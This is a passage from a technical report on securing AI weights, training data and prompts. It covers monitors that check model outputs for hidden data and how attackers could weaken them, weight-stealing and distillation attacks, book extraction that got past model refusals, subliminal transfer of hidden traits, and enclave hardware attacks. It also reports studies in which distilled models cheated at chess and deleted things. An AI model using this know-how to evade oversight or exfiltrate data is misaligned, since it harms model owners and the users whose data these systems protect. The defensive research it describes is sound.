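- The attacker can't choose or influence the seeds.

The random sample can be small. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the weights may already have been stolen by the time anyone reacts, unless the developer holds answers back until they pass the check. An upload limit would help by preventing a fast theft from finishing before anyone can react.

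The assumption about seeds may be hard to meet. In the paper's main threat model, outside attackers can choose the seeds for their own requests, but the researchers warn in an appendix that the protection becomes much weaker if an attacker can influence the seeds. The 0.5% figure also comes from ordinary prompts, and an attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties. The researchers say nobody yet knows how much this would help.

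Honest variation also differs between services. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the resulting texts led to more than one next token. With a Llama model on their own hardware, the figure was 0.2%. A developer that makes its servers more consistent therefore leaves less room for hidden data.

Using this scheme with enclaves would conflict with users' privacy, because the verifier has to read their prompts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the verification server could also run in an enclave. Users could then check its code by attestation, but on KingsGuard the logs would need their own approved release path. The verification server also holds a second copy of the weights, though it can have a very strict upload limit because it only needs to send verdicts.

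The check looks for changes to a model's normal behaviour, so it accepts anything the model would have written anyway. An answer that repeats a training record or a confidential prompt would pass, and so would answers a competitor collects to train a copy of the model.

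## Experiments on what a model's ordinary outputs reveal

An answer can reveal something about the model's weights, its training data or other text the model has processed, even when nobody has hijacked the server and the answer leaves by an approved path.

Researchers have measured these leaks on models with no taint tracking. The results should also apply to a model behind KingsGuard, because most of the attacks use only answers that the service is supposed to send.

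### Weights recovered through a public interface

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models by sending queries to the public interface. The last layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here g(p) is the list that the model computes from the prompt *p*, W is a matrix of weights with one row per token, and z is the list of scores. The attack is possible because the number *h*, called the hidden dimension, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

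A tiny model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens might produce the scores (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (4, 3, 7, 5) for three prompts. The third list is the sum of the first two. Any further list would also be a weighted sum of those two, because the model has only two internal numbers to vary. An attacker can therefore find the hidden dimension by collecting lists until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, then counting the lists that were not. The same lists determine W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

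OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used large biases to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and repeated this across the vocabulary.

Extracting the layer cost $4 for the model ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found only the hidden dimension, which OpenAI confirmed. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

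The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach earlier layers, which do more than multiply by a matrix.

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed the form of the output their interfaces return. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer accept the queries that the attack requires. The providers could not have used taint tracking to decide what to withhold, because scores and tokens both come from the weights and carry the same taint.

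A newer attack needs less access but reveals less. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an interface that returns only the log-probability of the token the model chose. They send strange prompts for which many next tokens are plausible, sample each prompt many times, and keep the tokens that appear for every prompt. This gives them a smaller table of scores with the same pattern.

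On 32 open models, the researchers' estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, with an average error of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion weights. The attack recovered no weights, and they did not try it on a production model. For a model with billions of weights, it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens.

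### Copying behaviour without copying weights

A competitor may not need a model's weights to imitate it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, calls this functional imitation and distinguishes it from attacks that recover exact parameters.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, roughly 670 per account.

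If the average answer had 500 tokens, the campaigns collected about 8 billion tokens. The service in the earlier example, which produces a million tokens a second, would send that many in a little over two hours. At 1.5 bits per token, the compressed text would take up 1.5 GB, less than a thousandth of a 2 TB model. An upload limit low enough to prevent this collection would also prevent the service from operating.

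How much a student gains depends heavily on what it could do before. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models:

| Training data | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
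| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on school maths is large, but the untrained student scored below 1%, which suggests that it also failed to follow the answer format. On the harder test, the worked solutions raised the score by only 1 to 5 percentage points over final answers alone.

*DistillGuard* (2026) found no such gain for a stronger student. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.4% on 500 maths problems before distillation and 67.8% after learning from a larger model in the same family. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data, the student's score fell to 31.4%, well below its original score, though a real attacker would keep the original model in that case.

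Commercial services often hide their models' full reasoning, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports attacks that recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models. Providers had blocked these attacks by August 2026.

Developers can also alter the answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes statistical watermarks, which help a developer recognise a copied model afterwards, and sampling methods that try to make answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. These defences work on the content of an answer and on the pattern across many answers, neither of which is recorded by a taint bit.

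### Training text in the answers of production models

A model can also repeat its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Apart from those opening words, all the recovered text came from the model.

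The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. They divided the number of matching words by the length of the book. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal first? |
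|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of them. It also shows an unusually bad case, because Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training had ended, and none of the four models could continue it.

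Filters reduced the amount of memorised text in the models' outputs but often failed to stop it. Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty response with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude refused some requests for long passages. Changing the request settings avoided most of these blocks. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more memorised text by restarting at each chapter and retrying after refusals.

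A model trained to refuse requests for memorised text still holds that text in its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three large models (training them a little further). For each author, the researchers trained on some of the author's books and held back one or two others, 81 in total. When they then gave the models plot summaries of the held-back books, they found that fine-tuning had restored word-for-word recall of those books. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore cannot rely on the refusals it trained in earlier.

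**How often a passage appears in the training data most affects whether a model reproduces it.** *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined open models with searchable training data. The researchers gave two of the models the start of a training passage and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched. The models reproduced the text in about 1% of attempts when the passage occurred once in the data, and in 45% to 49% when it occurred ten or more times. The higher rates come from only 26 passages, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling chance.

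This helps to reconcile two findings about the same model. Google's own audit, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), found that the Gemini 2 models reproduce long training passages much less often than its earlier models did, and found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised. Yet Ahmed and colleagues recovered three quarters of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An audit's average over a large sample of text can be low even when an attacker who picks the most widely copied book can extract much of it.

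Output that matches training data is not always a leak. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models can reproduce predictable text that they never saw in training, or copy text from the prompt. It proposes comparing each passage with similar text from outside the training data, and counting the passage as extracted only if the model is clearly more likely to produce it than its predictability would explain. If a hospital's model completes "the patient reports chest" with "pain", that is not evidence of a leak, but a correct record number would be.

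### Training methods that reduce memorisation

Changing how a model is trained works better than filtering its answers, because it affects what the weights contain. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with a method intended to prevent memorisation. To test the method, the developers planted passages from old books in the training data. When they prompted the model with 500 tokens from a planted passage, its continuation matched the real one no better than their baseline. A few passages still seemed to leave a trace, especially those the model saw early in training.

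*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to a version of Google's open Gemma model. Unlike the measurement in Apertus, differential privacy guarantees a limit on extraction. Suppose a secret seven-digit number appears in one training record, ε is 2 and δ is negligible. A model trained without the record would produce that number by chance once in ten million tries. With the record, the chance is at most e² times as high, or about 7.4 in ten million.

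The guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same number appears in ten records, the factor becomes e²⁰, about 485 million, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. Models also memorise repeated passages most readily, so a developer who relies on differential privacy still has to remove duplicates or treat all of one person's records as a single unit.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

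So far, a careful reader could in principle recognise the leaked material. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that no reader would notice, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A teacher model receives a hidden instruction to love cats.
2. Users ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
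3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million such lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

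*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that more than preferences can pass this way. They trained a teacher to count letters in text and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. A third student, trained on number lists, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games in a computer chess task, up from 10.9%.

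Some of these results depend on token probabilities as well as the text of the answers. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. In a fourth test, the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. A student that saw those probabilities learned part of the function, while a student that saw only the chosen tokens learned only the answer format. Withholding probabilities, as many services began to do after the 2024 attack on the last layer, therefore also weakens this channel.

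Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student start from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained a student from a different family, Llama, on the Qwen teacher's numbers, and the student named cats in only a few percent of its answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

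In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models to find out what a teacher and student must share for a preference for an animal to transfer between them. They counted a trial as a success if the student showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of trials succeeded, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When they had different starting weights and saw training data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points. When they had different architectures, 14% succeeded, with a median rise of 2.5 points. No single shared property was necessary, but transfer between unrelated models was usually very weak.

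Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which adds a small adapter to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They found that transfer peaked at a certain adapter size and vanished when they retrained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in its training, and in 12.9% when the researchers left the instructions out. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they retrained all the weights of a small model, so adapters cannot be the whole explanation.

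Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal is in how often each number occurs in the teacher's lists. They replaced the lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies but no other pattern. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in one family of small models, and 5% to 36% in another family.

An outsider can rarely exploit this against a closed model, because they would need a copy of the model it started from. But when a company adds a private adapter to a public model, anyone can download the starting model. A customer could train it on the company's answers to harmless questions and possibly acquire some of what the adapter had learned. Nobody in these studies attempted such a theft, and the nearest evidence concerns accidental transfer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models picked up a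 teacher model's habit of deleting things. They deleted things in 35.5% of tests, compared with 1.2% for the baseline, and the rate in individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

### Where a value came from and what it says

If a user asked two copies of a medical assistant for a certain patient's diagnosis, the copy trained on a hospital's records might name the right disease, while the copy trained without them guessed wrongly.

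Both servers multiplied secret weights by numbers from the prompt, followed the same release path and sent ten tokens. Their taint bits and hashes were all the same, but only one answer revealed a medical record, because of the weight values set in training. A data-flow policy records only where a value came from, so it cannot distinguish the two answers.

The cat experiment has the same structure, but there the label is more accurate than a human reader. A taint tracker would correctly label the numbers as coming from a secret instruction. The mistake would happen at release, when someone checked the numbers, saw nothing about cats and removed the label.

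This problem arises in practice with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. An agent combines documents from many sources, and its designers need to know which of them its next action may depend on. Researchers have tried three rules for labelling what the model produces.

### Giving an answer every label the model has read

The simplest rule treats the model as an opaque function and gives its output the labels of all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as the only safe assumption for now and more precise tracking through a language model as an open problem.

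*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into FIDES, a Microsoft system for controlling agents. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label that lists who may read it, and an answer based on two documents may go only to people who may read both. A second label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary program code checks both labels against a policy.

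The second label is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Under the simple rule, one untrusted email makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted, and the policy then blocks most useful actions.

FIDES limits this by keeping untrusted data out of the main model's input. Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague. The main model receives only a placeholder for the emails. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to write the summary, and receives another placeholder in return. It then passes that placeholder to the messaging tool, so the emails can affect the summary but not who receives it.

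Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test with attacks:

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
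| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The policy stopped every attack, but the ordinary agent then completed only half as many tasks. FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of the loss. Some of the remaining failures were GPT-4o's mistakes with the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks. The policy itself causes other failures, however capable the model is. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay whatever is due on an untrusted invoice, the policy blocks the payment.

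These labels also miss implicit flows, such as a web search that the agent makes only when a confidential email mentions a merger. FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a property defined by Schoepe and colleagues that is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive to be useful. *SPA* (2026) goes further than FIDES. It has the agent write a plan first, then labels every step inside a branch or loop with the data that decided it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for agents and gives it a form of noninterference that allows for the randomness of language models.

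All this concerns documents the agent reads while working. FIDES treats the model as trusted and public, so the weights have no restrictive label. A memorised medical record could therefore appear in an answer classed as public under the policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, also assumes a trustworthy model, so its method would not protect against a trained-in trigger like the French one above.

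Labelling the weights would not help much, because an answer could then go only to someone entitled to read every training record, and usually nobody is. The rule would be more useful with the separate modules that Tiwari and colleagues trained for each set of data, because an answer would then need only the labels of the modules that produced it.

### Removing labels that made no difference

Most answers depend on only a few of the documents in front of the model, so a less cautious rule would drop the labels of the others. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can safely drop the labels of the other messages, because the model generated it without reading those messages. A small leak may remain, since the choice of which messages to leave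 out can depend on what they say.

*GIF* (2026) directly measures how much one part of the input influences the answer. It slightly changes the model's internal representation of that part and calculates how much the probabilities of possible answers shift. If the probabilities barely change, little information has passed from that part to the answer, and a policy can relax the label.

Measuring the effect of small changes to an input can miss the effect of larger ones. Suppose a confidential file gives a salary of £40,000 and someone asks whether it is above £100,000. The answer "no" reveals that the salary is no more than £100,000, but changing the salary to £41,000 or £39,000 doesn't change the answer, so the salary seems to have no influence on it. The `leak` fragment presents the same difficulty, because the program reveals the secret bit by skipping an assignment.

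Another problem, suggested by subliminal learning, is that tiny influences add up. Suppose a hidden instruction raises the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.2%. Nobody could detect this in a single list of ten numbers, and a test of influence might reasonably ignore it. But in 10,000 lists, the number would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, while chance alone would usually change the count by only about 30. A policy that relaxes labels one answer at a time would therefore need a running total for each secret, like a privacy budget.

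### Choosing answers from a short list

Under the strictest rule, FIDES can force the second model to answer yes or no, or to pick one item from a fixed list, and it records this restriction in the label. For example, the main model needs only one bit to find out whether an untrusted email contains a meeting request. A policy can accept that bit even if it would reject free text from the same email, because an attacker cannot fit instructions into a yes or no.

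The log₂ N bound from the previous section applies to such answers whatever the model learned in training, so this is the only one of the three rules that also covers memorised text and hidden traits.

The published benchmark does not show how well constrained answers work. Costa and colleagues left them out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks do not need them. They would matter most in the banking and Slack settings, where about 43% of tasks require the agent to look at data before deciding what to do, compared with 10% or less in the office and travel settings.

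Even a one-bit answer can do a lot of harm, for example by revealing whether a patient has HIV. Small answers also add up, and twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one name out of a million. The rule suits an agent's internal decisions far better than a chatbot's replies, because someone who asks for a letter or a computer program needs free text, which can contain anything the model has learned.

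## Enclaves in use and the attacks on them

Companies already serve AI models from enclaves, but Apple, Google and NVIDIA describe no taint tracking in the systems they sell or operate. These systems rely on attestation, limits on how data can leave, and outside inspection of the code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the security of the enclave hardware, mostly with attacks that a taint rule would not have stopped.

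### What the operators check

Large services mostly use confidential virtual machines, enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a reference design, not a running service. The enclave has no network connection of its own, so encrypted weights, keys, prompts and answers all pass through one tunnel to a program on the host machine, which forwards them. On Amazon's version of the technology, that program keeps a list of the outside services the enclave may contact. The list could stop an intruder inside the enclave from sending data to an arbitrary address, but a hostile cloud operator could ignore it, because the list is on the operator's side of the tunnel.

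The design focuses more on the key that decrypts the weights. Storing it in the cloud company's key service is most convenient, but anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account could then change the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. The owner could instead run a key service on its own machine, which would have to check attestations correctly. Alternatively, the key service could run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights effectively requires this for the most dangerous models. For such models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

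Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a running service that handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Until June 2026 it used only Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that some requests would go to machines in Google's data centres with Intel TDX and NVIDIA graphics processors. A user's device trusts only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple publishes every binary so that outside researchers can inspect it. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware, in which it can add entries but not change old ones.

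 The ledger makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine.

The secret here is the user's request, and the answer goes back to the user's device. Apple requires "stateless computation", which means that a machine keeps nothing once it has answered. Several measures limit what an intruder could reach:

- A separate process reads the incoming network data for each request.
- The shared software that runs the model restarts after a short time.
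- A separate virtual machine, with no outside inputs, holds the keys.

These barriers do part of what a taint tracker does, since an intruder who exploits the code that reads requests does not get the keys. GIFT-CC adds a check on which user's data is in an answer, and Apple describes no such check. Apple also said that the version on Google's machines would get its full protections gradually over the summer of 2026.

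Google Cloud supplies the machines for this service. Its Titan chip checks that each one starts with the right software, while TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors protect the data during computation. NVIDIA describes the arrangement as confidential inference for models that Apple and Google built together. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the graphics processor needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to provide this protection, so a break in TDX or SEV-SNP also exposes the model's inputs and outputs.

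| System | What the hardware attests | What may leave | Who approves the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The enclave program and the software it starts from | Whatever the program sends through the tunnel | The model owner and the cloud company, and users too if the source is public |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | The software from firmware to application | Answers to the user's device | Apple, with published binaries |
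| Google's confidential analytics | The analysis program | Results that have passed a privacy step | Whoever approves the analysis in advance |
| NVIDIA's confidential graphics processors | The chip and its firmware | Data encrypted for the enclave on the main processor | The customer, for the program that uses the chip |

In all four, approval applies to a whole program. Once the program is running, the hardware does not distinguish an answer from a copy of the weights.

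### Approving an analysis instead of a path

Google also uses enclaves to compute statistics about people's devices. In its confidential federated analytics, devices upload encrypted data, and only a pre-approved analysis program may decrypt it. sysdesign-wiki, a site that catalogues large computer systems, lists TDX and SEV-SNP as the enclaves that run the program. Results leave the enclave only after a privacy step, such as adding noise.

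Suppose an approved program counts the phones on which someone has typed a new word. The true count is 5,000, and the program adds random noise that usually changes it by one or two. The published number is still useful, but nobody can use it to tell whether a particular person typed the word. Unlike KingsGuard's hash, Google's approval covers the amount of noise, because the noise setting is part of the attested program.

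Approving the program has the opposite weakness, because the attestation remains valid even if an attacker exploits a bug to jump past the noise routine. KingsGuard's hash would change in that case. The two checks would work well together, because the approved program fixes the amount of noise and the hash confirms that the program followed the right path to the release.

Neither check is easy to apply to a chatbot. With a count, it is clear where to add noise and how much each person affects the result, but this is not true of a letter or a computer program. Google's method suits uses of AI that produce totals, such as measuring how often a model's users ask about a certain subject.

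Google does not treat an enclave as enough to protect privacy, even for totals. sysdesign-wiki's *TDXray (side-channel research)* quotes a Google post of 27 May 2026 that says researchers regularly find side channels that can defeat an enclave's guarantees. The post describes a design that adds cryptographic protection.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, it announced preliminary controls on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its models, in order to protect the weights. The reasoning is the same as for Greenblatt's upload limits. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

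RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* gives more conventional advice. It lists six controls on the weights of deployed models, covering access rights, encryption and storage on secure servers, but none restricts outgoing traffic. Encryption at rest and in transit also does little against an intruder in the serving program, because the weights must be readable to that program.

RAND's 2024 report, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, says that a model that needs protection from state-backed thieves should run in an enclave with defences against physical attack. The makers of the main server enclaves do not promise such defences.

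### Attacks on the memory bus

Data travels between a server's processor and its memory along a set of wires called the memory bus. Enclave hardware encrypts this data. An attacker with physical access to the machine can observe or change the traffic by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Three attacks of this kind became public in 2025. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two on DDR4, an older generation of memory: WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham. WireTap's interposer only reads the signals, while Battering RAM's changes them so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory and the attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace and that the weakness is hard to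 fix in software because it lies in the hardware's architecture.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, though earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

The attack works because server enclaves use deterministic encryption. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who learns what one encrypted value means can recognise it when it appears there again. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to 1 TB, which large models need.

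With this method, Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation keys from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign statements falsely claiming that any program was running in an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a graphics processor in a different computer, and ran a language model application without enclave protection.

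A model owner who accepted such a forged attestation would send the key for the weights to an unprotected machine, where the thief could read the whole model. KingsGuard would not prevent this, because the machine that receives the key need not use KingsGuard.

A cheaper attack on DDR5 followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes the memory discard selected writes. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On TDX, they used this to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They also gave their own virtual machine the attested identity of a legitimate program. TDX's stronger memory protection mode would block the debug attack but not the false identity.

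| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Systems affected | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Physical access | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel: outside the threat model |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Limited physical access | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel: outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; NVIDIA attestation | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
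| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | One short visit, then control of the host's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Disclosure coordinated with Intel and AMD |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel has not changed its position on physical attacks and cannot repair the encryption with an update to existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

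Dropped writes could also undermine taint tracking. KingsGuard keeps its taints in main memory, so if an interposer discarded an update to one line of taints, up to 512 newly written secret words could keep an old taint of 0 and leave the enclave without a hash check. This is an inference from the two designs. KingsGuard's threat model excludes physical attacks.

The practical defence for now is to restrict physical access to the machines. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose. For parts that could expose user data, Apple also requires attestations from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough. But guarding a data centre does not protect customers from the company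 that runs the guarding. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain access to the machines.

### Attacks that need only software

AMD's enclaves also failed several times in 2026 against attacks that required no physical access. In each case the attacker controls the host's software, as a malicious cloud operator would. SEV-SNP is meant to resist this kind of attacker.

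In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that misdirects memory traffic inside the processor while the machine starts up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack works every time, gives the host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory, and can forge attestations. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same result in a different way. A security processor sets up the memory protections at start-up, and the attack redirects that processor's writes to a device the attacker controls, so the protections never take effect.

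*SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reported on Mior and Skyfall on 13 November. AMD's fixes for the affected firmware and microcode were dated 12 August, but AMD planned to give server makers the full platform updates only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for their server maker to release the updates.

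Updates may not be enough to secure AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how to extract the permanent secret from which these chips derive their attestation keys. An attacker with this secret can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including a future one that fixes the flaw that exposes the secret. AMD replied that this flaw needed no action, because an attacker must first exploit another flaw that AMD had already disclosed. A cautious model owner could refuse to send keys to any Milan machine.

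KingsGuard's checks might help against StackWarp, an attack that the German research centre CISPA disclosed in January. The attack lets the host alter a pointer that a protected program uses to track its function calls, and thereby divert the program. A diverted program would have the wrong control-flow hash, but the attack can also change the program's data, which the hash does not cover. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated the flaw low severity and had offered patches for its server processors since July 2025.

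### Prompts and weights from patterns of memory access

A host can also learn secrets without decrypting anything, by observing which parts of memory a program uses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed users' prompts from a TDX virtual machine this way. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table to find its number. Each piece leads to a different place in the table, and the table's layout is public, so a host that observes which places the tokenizer visits can work out the text.

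The leak happens on the main processor before the graphics processor receives anything, so NVIDIA's protections do not help. KingsGuard's published rules would not help either, because they restrict memory addresses that depend on secrets only outside the enclave, and the tokenizer's lookup table is inside. BliMe would stop the tokenizer at its first secret-dependent lookup. GIFT-CC avoids the problem on the server by having the user's device split the text into tokens.

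Hornetz and colleagues built a replacement table that the program reads in the same pattern whatever the prompt. It handled the full 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.2 and added little time compared with the time the model takes to answer. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise says that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known behaviour outside AMD's threat model. The researchers warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. In Apple's later design, the host's operating system is part of the software that Apple must approve and publish, so an operator could not simply install the tracing software there.

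**Weights can leak through the same kind of pattern.** *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from a neural network in an SGX enclave. A network passes the sum of its weighted inputs through an activation function, and common software libraries run different code for large and small sums. Suppose a weight *w* multiplies an input *x*, and the library switches code when the result reaches 2. If the host sees the switch at *x* = 4, then *w* is 0.5. The demonstration used a small network, and a similar attack on a large language model would need far more observations.

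Specialised chips can have this weakness too. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on image-network accelerators that recovers the network's structure and then its weights from memory accesses, even though the memory stays encrypted. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of enclave attacks also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracts weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. None of these attacks sends weights through an approved exit, so an upload limit would not count those weights.

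### Topics from the size and timing of answers

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about a conversation without access to the server. Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, as the model produces it, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets.

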